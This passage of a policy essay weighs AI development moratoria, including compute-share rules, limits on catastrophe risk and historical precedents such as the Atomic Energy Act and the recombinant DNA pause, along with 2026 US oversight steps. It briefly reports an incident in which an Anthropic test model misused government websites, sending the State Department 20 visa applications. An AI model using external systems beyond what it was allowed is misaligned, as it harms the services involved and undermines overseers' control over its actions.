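A moratorium could fix how companies divide their computing power. A company might have to use at least 70 per cent for outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research, which would leave 5 per cent for making models more capable. A company that had used half for capability research would have to cut that share to a tenth of its previous level. Companies would also have to publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions, so that they would gain little by disguising capability research as safety research.

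Lifland and colleagues are unsure how much publication to require, because companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them. They suggest starting with 5 per cent of computing power for safety and raising the share if the arrangement works. In their modelling, they assume that the safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5 per cent of computing power would, which makes the cut in the example only fivefold. They also concede that a fixed share adds most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak, when time is less valuable.

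**Older models for AI research.** Companies could use a model to help with AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. That is at least three times the wait Amodei suggested. If a company finished a model every four months, its researchers would be using one two or three generations behind its newest.

This avoids having to define recursive self-improvement, but auditors would still have to decide what counts as AI research. Lifland and colleagues think auditors could learn to do this. They would like exceptions for safety research and testing, but would drop those exceptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to exploit. The rule would slow progress most if AI turned out to accelerate research a great deal, so people who doubt that AI will do this have less reason to object.

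Under a **limit on risk**, outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum. A company with good evidence of safety could then go faster, which is why Lifland and colleagues think this proposal would be the best if governments carried it out well.

In their example, the chance of an AI takeover is 75 per cent at full speed and about 40 per cent under the limit. They translate the 40 per cent into a limit of roughly 1 per cent a month for each of three companies. At that rate, the combined risk reaches 40 per cent in about 17 months, but the dangerous period lasts 18 months even at full speed. If regulation makes that period longer, the monthly limit has to be lower.

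Nobody knows how to measure such a risk to the nearest per cent. Lifland and colleagues worry that companies would pressure the assessors, and that a government could use the assessors' subjective judgments to punish a company it disliked. Given Anthropic's experience in 2026, that worry is reason enough to start with computing power, where favouritism is easier to spot.

### Software without a chokepoint

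Commenting on the June order against Anthropic, the R Street Institute argued that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. Inspectors can check a machine's serial number and visit the building where it is supposed to be. With a cloud model, there is no such site to visit for each customer, users can disguise their location, and an American can forward the model's answers to a foreigner.

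The argument is convincing for a rule that admits some users and excludes others. It does not apply to large training runs or to a rule that shuts a model down for everyone. The company controls the servers, and Anthropic shut a model down for everyone within hours. For training runs, Just Security calls computing power the most promising lever for democratic control because it is the most physical, and frontier models need vast numbers of specialised chips from a handful of firms.

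According to Lawfare, a government can require a licence at each of three stages of frontier AI development: acquiring hardware, training a model and deploying it. The hardware stage gives inspectors the most time to act.

### Moving abroad

Companies might respond to a national halt by moving abroad. Moving would be slow for the largest developers, because they would need data centres, electricity and chips in the new country. The United States could require export licences for the chips and model weights they wanted to take with them. It has also restricted people before, when in October 2022 it barred Americans from helping some Chinese factories make advanced chips.

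Renting an existing foreign data centre would be quicker. In 2025 the United States was encouraging American companies to build in the Gulf, and CNAS (2025) recommended attaching security measures and safeguards to such projects. A government could also attach a limit on training to them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which models its proposals on nuclear inspections and the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, treats access to advanced chips as a key incentive for countries to join. Control over that access gives the United States influence over countries that depend on American technology, but less over China, which makes its own chips.

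Knowledge is much harder to keep within a country. A researcher who moves abroad can take years of experience without taking any files, and the fewer chips a good model requires, the more useful that experience becomes to a small foreign company. A short halt might not make many people move, but a long one would give them time to find jobs abroad and give their new employers time to build models.

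### What one country can enforce

A country that hosts the leading developers could probably halt their large training runs by itself, ban them from releasing new models, or require them to reserve a minimum share of computing power for customers. It would have authority over the companies and could put inspectors in their data centres. A rule about which models engineers may use also looks feasible, but it would need evaluators inside every company and a workable definition of AI research. A ban on discovering better algorithms would be hard to enforce even within that country, because much of the work is reading, thinking and small experiments.

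A halt in the United States alone could delay powerful AI worldwide only until China caught up. Lifland and colleagues put the American lead at four to eight months, but estimate that China would take about a year to close it if the United States stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. After that, the halt would still bind American companies but would no longer keep the most capable AI from advancing, so a delay of several years would need China's cooperation.

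Inspection would also have to be tougher between rival states. A company is unlikely to tamper with monitoring equipment in its own data centre, but a government might, so Lifland and colleagues want monitoring built into hardware. They also worry about "dark compute", chips that no inspector knows about. McCandlish's figures add to this worry, because if developers can train dangerous models with 10²⁵ operations, inspectors have to find clusters of 10,000 chips as well as the giant data centres. backslashN fears that unmonitored clusters may soon be able to train such models, if they cannot already.

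Tomasik's moratorium, which would cover only private developers, would be one of the easier halts to enforce at home, because the state could leave its own data centres out of the inspections. A foreign government, however, would most want to inspect those data centres.

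## When states have restrained their own developers during a rivalry

If the cadets Chalmers met at West Point were right, a government that sees a rival close behind will not halt its own developers. Several episodes since 1945 test this, though none involved an industry like today's AI industry. In some, the government stopped companies. In others it stopped its own work, and in one the scientists stopped without being told to.

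### The Atomic Energy Act

Tomasik imagined a moratorium that stops companies while the state carries on. The closest precedent for this is the US Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima. The Manhattan Project had built the first atomic bombs during the war, and in the act Congress gave control of almost all of the technology to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission.

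Under the Act, only the commission could own fissionable material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) or the plants that made it in quantity. The Act barred patents on inventions useful only for making this material or for atomic weapons, and cancelled existing ones with compensation. It also created a category of information, "restricted data", which covered the making of weapons and fissionable material and the use of that material to generate power. Such information was secret from the moment it existed, even if a private scientist had worked it out alone. Disclosing it in order to harm the United States could carry the death penalty. The commission could license private uses of atomic energy, but only after reporting to Congress on the likely consequences, and no company built its own power reactor under the Act.

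Rivalry with the Soviet Union made these rules stricter. In February 1946, while the Senate was working on the bill, the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that had collected atomic secrets. Legislators responded by tightening the secrecy provisions. Every company with its own nuclear research would have given spies another target, so fear of a foreign power was a reason to restrict companies.

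The government's own programme grew quickly. The United States had nine atomic bombs in 1946 and about 1,700 in 1954, and it tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1952. Companies did much of this work as contractors. General Electric ran the plutonium plant at Hanford and Union Carbide ran the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, but the government owned both sites and decided what they made.

The Act therefore supports Tomasik's second claim, because a government that took an arms race seriously did shut private developers out. But the Act did not slow weapons development, and other countries continued their own programs. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Britain, which had been a partner in the wartime project until the Act cut it off from American information, tested its own in 1952. If excluding companies delayed anything, it was probably civilian nuclear power.

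The United States barred companies from owning reactors in 1946, when officials worried that rivals would learn its nuclear secrets. The ban lasted eight years. From 1951 the Atomic Energy Commission let a few groups of companies study its reactor work, and they wanted reactors of their own. By 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain were both building nuclear power stations, and American officials feared losing the lead in civilian nuclear energy. To speed up development, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which let companies own reactors under licence, see some restricted data and patent civilian inventions. The government kept ownership of the fuel until 1964 and has kept control of weapons ever since. Companies still hesitated to build, so in 1957 Congress capped their liability for accidents.

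Excluding companies was also cheap in 1946. The government had already paid about $2 billion for the Manhattan Project and owned the plants, and hardly any company had a nuclear business to lose. In 2026, AI companies own the models and employ the researchers. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, and that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus described a path to more than $2 trillion. Taking over their work so that the state could carry on without them would cost far more than excluding companies did in 1946.

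### The recombinant DNA pause

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, the new technique of joining genes from different organisms. The first kind gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the second put genes from cancer-causing and other animal viruses into bacteria. No government ordered the pause, but as far as anyone knows every laboratory complied.

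The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories took precautions that matched the risk of each experiment. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of American medical research, issued detailed guidelines based on this approach. An institution that broke them could lose its grants.

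A company that took no NIH money had no grants to lose if it broke the agency's rules. In 1977 Congress considered several bills that would have extended the rules to industry, but passed none of them. Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, had opened in April 1976. One of its two founders, Herbert Boyer, had signed Berg's letter.

In the race to make human insulin in bacteria, for example, a university team in San Francisco used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified, and had to destroy its results and start again. Genentech and its academic partners built their insulin genes from chemicals instead of taking them from human cells, so the strictest rules did not apply to them, and they won in 1978. Most companies said they followed the guidelines voluntarily. That became easier in 1979, when the NIH began to relax the guidelines because the dangers now seemed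 smaller than scientists had feared.

The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and MIT in July 1976. Seven months later it replaced the halt with safety rules that applied to everyone in the city, including companies. Biotechnology companies moved there anyway, and Cambridge is now one of the industry's main centres. So strict local rules do not always drive developers away, at least when the rules are clear and the researchers a company wants to hire already live nearby.

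The pause is a poor test of the West Point view, because the scientists involved did not think they were in a race between states. It is a better guide to restraint that depends on public money, which frontier AI developers can mostly do without.

### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defences against them. He extended the decision to toxins in February 1970, and the government had destroyed its stockpile by 1973. It did this alone, before any treaty required it, while the Soviet Union had its own biological weapons programme.

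The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union expanded its weapons programme after signing it in 1972. From about 1973 it set up a network of supposedly civilian institutes, Biopreparat, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Some of them tried to make germs more dangerous with the same genetic techniques that had worried Berg. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992, when President Yeltsin ordered the offensive programme to end.

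The cadets' view therefore fails as a general rule. The United States stopped developing biological weapons while the Soviet Union continued, and the American halt has lasted for more than 50 years. But Nixon gave up little that he wanted. His advisers thought biological weapons were unreliable in battle and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons. They also feared that poorer countries would learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The US government did not know how large the Soviet programme would become, and might have reversed the decision if it had.

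The American government expects far more from AI than Nixon's advisers expected from anthrax. It also has no substitute for AI, whereas in 1969 it could rely on nuclear weapons instead of biological ones. But the argument about poorer countries still applies. American advances in AI leak to followers, so a government might slow its own developers to avoid teaching its rivals.

### The funding pause on virus research

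In October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for "gain-of-function" experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease in mammals. It also asked researchers who already had funding to stop such experiments voluntarily. It acted after a series of accidents in government laboratories that summer, including one that may have exposed dozens of workers to live anthrax.

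The pause at first stopped 21 projects. The NIH later exempted ten, mostly because they were useful for public health, which left eight influenza projects and three on MERS. The pause ended in December 2017, after a little over three years, when the government began to review each risky proposal before funding it. Reviewers soon approved two bird flu projects that the pause had interrupted.

Private and foreign laboratories with other funding could continue this research throughout the first pause. No government regarded the research as a race, so the United States gave up little by pausing. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another funding pause on dangerous gain-of-function research. He also told officials to draw up a strategy for research that receives no federal money, which the first pause had not covered. He is evidently willing to stop some dangerous research when he sees nothing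 to win by pursuing it.

### Greenwood's finding

*International cooperation vs. AI arms race* quotes Ted Greenwood's 1986 conclusion that no arms control agreement had inhibited a technology that the United States "actually wanted to pursue at the time of agreement" and was able to pursue while the agreement lasted. The only clear candidate he found on the Soviet side was the SALT II treaty of 1979, which may have inhibited Soviet programmes by limiting how many separately aimed warheads each existing missile could carry.

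Both of Greenwood's conditions matter. The renunciation of biological weapons fits his rule, because the United States no longer wanted them. But the rule is nearly true by definition, since anyone can explain away a successful treaty by saying the country could not have wanted the weapon very much.

In a later paper, Greenwood conceded that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty was arguably more significant. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in December 1987 and destroyed 2,692 missiles within four years. According to *The INF Treaty*, the agreement verifiably dismantled two classes of ground-launched missile. Greenwood pointed out that even this treaty stopped only one application of a known technology. Both countries could still put similar missiles on ships and aircraft.

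The INF Treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of breaking it. By then, other countries had built up missiles of the banned ranges, and *The INF Treaty* suggests that the agreement may have been too rigid to adapt. An AI treaty with a fixed compute threshold would run the same risk, since algorithms improve and new countries may join the race.

The strongest counterexample to Greenwood is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted defences against nuclear missiles. The US Army wanted such defences, and the Senate had approved a system called Safeguard in 1969 by a single vote. The treaty allowed each country two sites, later reduced to one, and banned the development and testing of anti-missile systems based in space, at sea or in the air. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), the Nixon administration had several purposes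 in negotiating the treaty, so it did not simply trade away a weapon it valued.

The treaty's history in the 1970s fits Greenwood's rule fairly well. Nobody could build a defence that would stop a large Soviet attack, and in 1975 the House voted to close America's only site the day after it became fully operational. The 1980s fit the rule less well. President Reagan wanted space-based defences, and in 1985 his administration adopted a looser reading of the treaty that would have allowed more realistic tests. The Senate's leading Democrats on defence rejected that reading. Their party won back the Senate in the 1986 elections, and in 1987 Congress limited spending to tests that fitted the strict reading. During a rivalry, the treaty and Congress together held back tests that the president's officials wanted and could have carried out.

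Greenwood could fairly reply that the United States had not wanted space-based defences "at the time of agreement", and that the treaty delayed experiments more than a working weapon. But the first point makes his finding much less discouraging, because it means an agreement can bind a later government that would never have signed it. The treaty lasted until June 2002, when President George W. Bush withdrew from it.

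None of this is direct evidence against a moratorium that covers only private developers. Greenwood was writing about agreements between states over weapons that the states themselves were building. In 1946 the United States strongly wanted atomic weapons but still shut companies out, because it could get the weapons without them. Greenwood's finding is a much stronger objection to a treaty like MIRI's, which would stop states as well. Such a treaty would need leaders in Washington and Beijing to stop wanting superintelligence, or at least to fear it more than they want it. The Center for New American Security's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* adds that sceptics expect AI to be especially hard to restrict because it is a general-purpose technology that civilians develop.

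### Washington in the autumn of 2026

Since September 2026, the US government has treated AI as both a race and a danger. Its first formal step was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which runs Elon Musk's AI business, signed it on 29 September. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards.

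Basu reports that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations" but contains none. Amodei signed it and told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks treated it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports that the president announced the force on 4 October, the weekend after that meeting. It is led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Five days later, Anthropic told the task force that Anthropic's models had misused government websites. One test model had sent the State Department 20 visa applications, but officials processed none of them.

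The task force responded with its strongest statement so far, telling all AI companies that reporting incidents and repairing the harm was "not optional" (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers. But the statement named no penalty or means of enforcement. It also applied only after an incident, and a company that promptly reported one and repaired the harm could go on training any model it chose.

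At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk. One is "model control and accountability", and the others are cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. The members did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. One member, the Pentagon official Emil Michael, is to build a system for companies to give early warning of hacks, breaches and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards).

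On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed dates for carrying out the accord. The table lists the main steps of the autumn and what a company is expected to do at each.

| Step | What companies are to do | Does it limit development? | Penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accord, 29 September | Set up controls, outside evaluation and board oversight | Only if a company's own controls do | None |
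| Task force statement, 9 October | Report incidents at once and repair the harm | No | None named |
| Early-warning system, planned | Tell the government about hacks, breaches and jailbreaks | No | Not yet known |
| First deadline, 31 December | Form a safety team, hire an outside auditor and publish a plan for technical controls | No | None |
| Second deadline, 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls, and aim to hold a board review | Only if the standards do | None |

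The internal standards come closest to restraint. The controls are meant to keep models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company that took this seriously might hold back a model that kept doing so, much as OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But each company writes its own standards. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

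The accord may be slightly more enforceable than it looks. One of the task force's vice-chairs, Andrew Ferguson, also runs the Federal Trade Commission, which has long punished companies for breaking public promises to their customers. If a company advertised that it had an outside auditor but had never hired one, the commission could call that deceptive. Such enforcement would make companies keep their promises, but they have promised very little that would slow them down.

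The only binding restraint on a frontier developer in 2026 was the June order against Anthropic, which lasted 18 days and restricted who could use two finished models. Since then, governments have only asked companies for information or left them to restrain themselves. Disclosure can still help make a later halt possible, because a government cannot stop a dangerous project it does not know about. The Atomic Energy Commission did not have this problem because it owned the laboratories.

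President Trump's statements in November make a stricter approach look unlikely for now. Early in the month he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. The first statement is a milder version of what the cadets told Chalmers. On a generous reading, it is compatible with a delay that made the United States lose only part of its lead, or with a halt that China joined.

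### The incident channel with China

The president has begun to talk to China about AI, though not about slowing down. According to Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree*, he and President Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents after a summit in Washington in late September. They also created a regular dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", a phrase both governments used in their statements (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The dialogue's next meeting was due by the end of November.

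Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that each country should be able to promptly warn the other of a serious incident involving its models. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

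The channel requires even less of companies than the task force does, since it only commits two governments to talk. Its obvious model is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. That hotline limited no weapons either, but less than two months later the two countries signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could check without inspecting each other's territory. The hotline did not cause the treaty, which they had been negotiating for years. But the episode shows that rivals can move quickly from warnings to limits if they have already worked out what to limit and how to check it, which the United States and China have not done for AI.

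### The next Congress

The Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, nearly six weeks before the task force's 120 days run out. They could pass a law that lets an agency halt training, but President Trump could veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so the Democrats would need many Republican votes.

They have more freedom to investigate. From January, their committee chairs can summon company executives and officials, and demand documents that the accord does not require companies to hand over. This is also a form of disclosure, but refusing carries legal penalties.

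Congress can also attach conditions to spending bills that a president would find hard to veto, as it did in 1987 with Reagan's missile defences. That worked because the government was paying for the tests. Frontier developers mostly spend their own money, so a spending bill could stop agencies from buying models from a company that refused to admit evaluators, but it could not stop the company from training its next model.

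## Weighing earlier acceleration against later restraint

Tomasik mentioned faster private development and possible moratoria side by side, but did not compare their sizes. Suppose official recognition of a race brings dangerous AI systems forward by a months. Suppose it also raises the chance of a timely moratorium (one that begins before those systems exist) by q, and that such a moratorium adds b months. On average, the net delay is

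q × b − a

Recognition therefore gains time only if q is larger than a ÷ b. If a is 6 months and b is 24 months, q must exceed 25 per cent. If a state programme continues while companies stop, the moratorium might add only 8 months, and q would then have to exceed 75 per cent.

These numbers are illustrations, not estimates. The table also covers a smaller speed-up and a US-only halt, which might gain about 12 months before China caught up.

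| Moratorium | Months added (b) | Break-even q if a = 6 | Break-even q if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binds every country's developers | 24 | 25% | 8% |
| Binds American developers only | 12 | 50% | 17% |
| Binds companies while a state programme continues | 8 | 75% | 25% |

So far the speed-up looks closer to two months than to six. Planned AI spending for 2026 is about 8 per cent above its earlier trend, which is less than two months of growth at 70 per cent a year. But the speed-up could be larger if government help prevented a slowdown, or if developers rush to finish before an expected ban.

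The least known input is q, the difference between the chance of a moratorium with recognition and the chance without it. No government has ever imposed a moratorium on frontier AI, so there is no record from which to estimate either chance. If the chance is 5 per cent without recognition and 20 per cent with it, q is 15 percentage points. With a at 6 and b at 24, recognition would then mean a net loss of 2.4 months on average. If a government sees AI only as a prize to be won, recognition could make a moratorium less likely, and q would be negative.

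A large a also tends to reduce q, because the faster companies go, the less time a government has to pass a law before dangerous systems arrive.

Measures weaker than a moratorium add fewer months of delay. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) examines Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. He assumes that six more generations of Claude remain once self-improvement takes off, so the waits would total at most 84 days. That could offset a two-month speed-up but not a six-month one.

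Averaging also hides how much the possible outcomes differ. Suppose a moratorium is impossible without recognition and has a 25 per cent chance with it. If recognition makes dangerous systems arrive six months early when no moratorium follows and 18 months late when one does, the average change is zero. A government that cares most about avoiding the worst case still should not be indifferent to that gamble.

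### Early months and late months

The formula counts every month equally, but safety researchers may learn much more in a month with advanced models than with primitive ones. That was Amodei's objection to the pause proposed in 2023. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

The essay *AI pause will likely backfire* made a similar case in the 2023 debate. It cited research that began before modern language models, such as Stuart Russell's work on "assistance games", in which a machine has to learn what a person wants. According to the essay, most people in the field now consider that work largely irrelevant to modern AI. On that reasoning, a pause would have led to more theory developed without advanced models, which would also have been of little use.

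Suppose a late month is worth three early ones. If recognition takes away six early months and a moratorium adds 24 late ones, the break-even q falls from 25 to about 8 per cent. But recognition may take away late months too. If a faster permit lets a company build a data centre sooner, that will also speed up the development of models it trains there years later. If all the lost months are late ones, the break-even q returns to 25 per cent.

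The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause asked companies to use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts would audit. It also asked governments to set up regulators and track large concentrations of computing power. None of that required more advanced models. The year before, AI Impacts' *Let’s think about slowing down AI* had criticized people worried about AI for dismissing a slowdown without giving it much thought.

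Amodei is probably right that laboratory research would have gained little in 2023, but governments could have started designing inspections then, without a pause. They had more than three years to do this while development continued, and mostly did not, which is some reason to doubt that they would have used an extra six months well.

Lifland (2026) argues in the AI Futures Project's reply, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China proved determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing. If he is right about the years required,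 a late delay of a year or two is not enough, and time lost earlier matters more than Amodei's argument suggests.

Another reason to halt early is that the wait is safer if it begins before models that could help people make biological weapons are widespread. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026), Joe Carlsmith points out that the world may become more dangerous during a halt, because existing AI could help more people make such weapons. Carlsmith works at Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in avoiding a halt, but he wrote the essay in a personal capacity, and it is more favourable to a halt than Amodei is.

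### Chips and ideas that accumulate during a halt

A halt on training does not necessarily stop factories from making chips or researchers from finding better algorithms. When the halt ends, companies can use all the accumulated chips and algorithms at once. Writers on AI call this an overhang.

Suppose computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year during a two-year halt, and the computation needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months. By the end of the halt, companies have about six times the computing power and need an eighth of the computation for the same performance. They could then train a model equivalent to one trained with 50 times the computation available before the halt. Without a halt, they would have reached that level through several generations of models and could have learned from the faults of each.

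This also means a two-year halt may delay development by less than two years. If companies make up half the lost ground soon after they restart, b is 12 instead of 24, and the break-even q doubles.

Both trends would probably slow, however. Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly if fewer people work on them, with fewer chips for experiments. Companies that cannot train new models would also have less reason to buy chips, although they would still need some to serve customers. A government could reduce the jump further by limiting chip purchases or by letting companies resume in stages. Carlsmith would prefer stages, with standards that companies have to meet at each new level of capability. He thinks it is misleading to imagine a single pause that solves the problem, after which the race resumes.

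Better algorithms also help anyone who ignores the halt. Carlsmith calculates that, at the same rate of progress, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would take a little over two years to match a leader that had stopped, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half years. He concludes that a large group of countries could probably keep dangerous systems from appearing for at least a few years by controlling chips, but that a halt lasting decades would be very hard to sustain.

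### What people lose by waiting

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If safe AI would cure diseases, each year of delay would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. The formula omits these deaths because it counts delay only as a gain.

Carlsmith discusses a 2026 analysis by Nick Bostrom that weighs these lives against the risk of catastrophe. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 per cent. Suppose that safe superintelligence would prevent all those deaths. Waiting another year is then worthwhile for people alive today if it lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left, which gives a higher death rate of 2.5 per cent, so a delay has to reduce the risk faster to be worthwhile.

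For someone who cares mainly about future generations, a smaller reduction in AI risk would justify delay. Carlsmith puts the chance that something other than AI, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys humanity's future at about 0.1 per cent a year. A year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points, even if safe superintelligence would completely remove those other dangers.

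He thinks the first few years of a halt would easily pass this test. That seems plausible if the initial risk is high and researchers have useful work to do, but it depends on how quickly they would make progress, which nobody has measured. In this calculation, even a very large risk does not justify waiting if waiting would not reduce it.

The same reasoning counts against waiting for near-certainty. Once safety research is progressing only slowly, another year of delay may do more harm than good. Carlsmith criticises advocates of restraint who want something like a formal proof of safety before development resumes. The 2025 statement's condition, broad scientific agreement that superintelligence can be safe, might be just as hard to meet.

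A halt could also outlast its purpose. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* notes that governments and scientists lifted some moratoria quickly, such as the one on recombinant DNA, while others later became permanent bans. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers a very long halt unlikely. She compares the worry to someone on fire refusing to let anyone put it out for fear of never being warm again. With trillions of dollars invested in AI, companies and their shareholders would push for a restart. But strict treaty conditions could last a long time if any one member could block a change.

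### Who gains power from a halt

Carlsmith's main worry about restraint is the power that a halt gives to whoever controls it. He does not think ordinary domestic regulation creates much of this danger, because the regulator does not have to build anything. The US Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aeroplane without owning an aircraft factory, and several manufacturers can still compete.

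A private-only moratorium removes this separation because the government forbids companies to build powerful AI and then builds it itself, much as the Atomic Energy Act made the government both owner and regulator of nuclear technology. The government's project would have no competitors at home and perhaps no outside inspectors. Officials could use its systems for surveillance or military control, and the companies that might have offered an alternative would have fallen behind. The eight months in the table count as a gain even if they end with officials using AI in these ways.

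Carlsmith has several replies to the worry about power, though none is specific to a private-only halt. Unrestrained AI development can also concentrate power in a company or government. A slower pace would give legislatures and courts more time to prepare. Countries could divide oversight among independent bodies, require transparency and set expiry dates for emergency powers. These safeguards would help, but a government with a secret military project would have strong reasons to exempt that project. A halt that also covers the state's own work avoids most of this problem.

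Independent oversight is harder to arrange between countries. A company can show its methods to a national regulator without showing them to its competitors. If an international body had to approve an American model, its Chinese staff might pass the design to Beijing, and the United States would worry about that before agreeing. Carlsmith thinks this could make it hard to allow any safe development during an international halt. A simple ban would not require countries to share designs, but it would give them no way to end it.

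He also worries about democracies losing their lead, and thinks people concerned with AI safety have been too reluctant to admit that drawback. If an American halt means China builds a dangerous system first, a year later than an American company would have, the delay counts as a gain of 12 months under the formula. Whether the delay is actually a gain depends on how much worse Chinese control would be than American control, and how likely anyone is to control the system at all.

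### Whether to talk about the race

Tomasik's friend thought he might do harm by discussing the subject. The concern is an information hazard, a risk from spreading true information. Here the information is that whoever builds powerful AI first may dominate everyone else. If officials learn this and start racing, *a* rises, but *q* may rise too if they learn that the same technology could destroy them. Publicity could therefore help or harm.

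Tomasik also mentioned the unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It arises when several well-meaning people can each take an action that affects everyone. Those who most overestimate the action's value are the most likely to take it, and everyone is affected even if only one person does.

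In their model, each person's estimate of the action's value is the true value plus a random error. Suppose that publicising the race has a true value of −1, so it does harm, and that the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single person has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking publicity is good. If n people judge independently, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is

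1 − 0.84ⁿ

which is about 58 per cent for five people and 82 per cent for ten. Bostrom and colleagues therefore want people in this position to discuss the decision with one another, or to demand stronger reasons before acting alone.

The model probably overstates the danger for AI races, because people who read the same essays tend to make the same mistakes. If all ten people made exactly the same error, the chance would stay at 16 per cent. Caution can also do harm. Bostrom and colleagues show that the curse works in reverse when any one person can block something good, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes a more favourable view of people who act without general consent.

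Staying silent works only if everyone else who knows also stays silent. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could lead to an enormous explosion and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he confided in colleagues because he feared a German bomb. Bostrom and colleagues say this started the British bomb project, although historians usually give more credit to a 1940 memorandum by two other physicists, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls. If the historians are right, Rotblat's silence would have changed little. Silence about AI would also have removed any chance that an informed government would prepare a moratorium.

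Briefing officials privately could alert the people able to order a halt without stirring up the public. But Rotblat's disclosure was also private, and he later left the Manhattan Project because he thought he had overestimated the German threat. When someone exaggerates a rival's progress in a closed meeting, outside experts cannot correct it. Altman's reported warning to intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese AGI project has this problem. A private briefing is safer when it concerns a specific technical danger, such as a way to bypass a model's safeguards, than a rival's intentions.

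Tomasik's fallback, in case open discussion proved too dangerous, was to argue for cooperation without mentioning a race. He noted that countries have plenty of other reasons to cooperate. For example, a government can support warnings about AI accidents simply because accidents cross borders. But he recognised that such appeals are less persuasive. Officials also need to know that a rival might cheat before they will pay for inspections.

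Carlsmith argues that the choice of words matters because a race between states may be closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is how people often describe races between states and between companies. In a stag hunt, each side wants to cooperate as long as it expects the other to.

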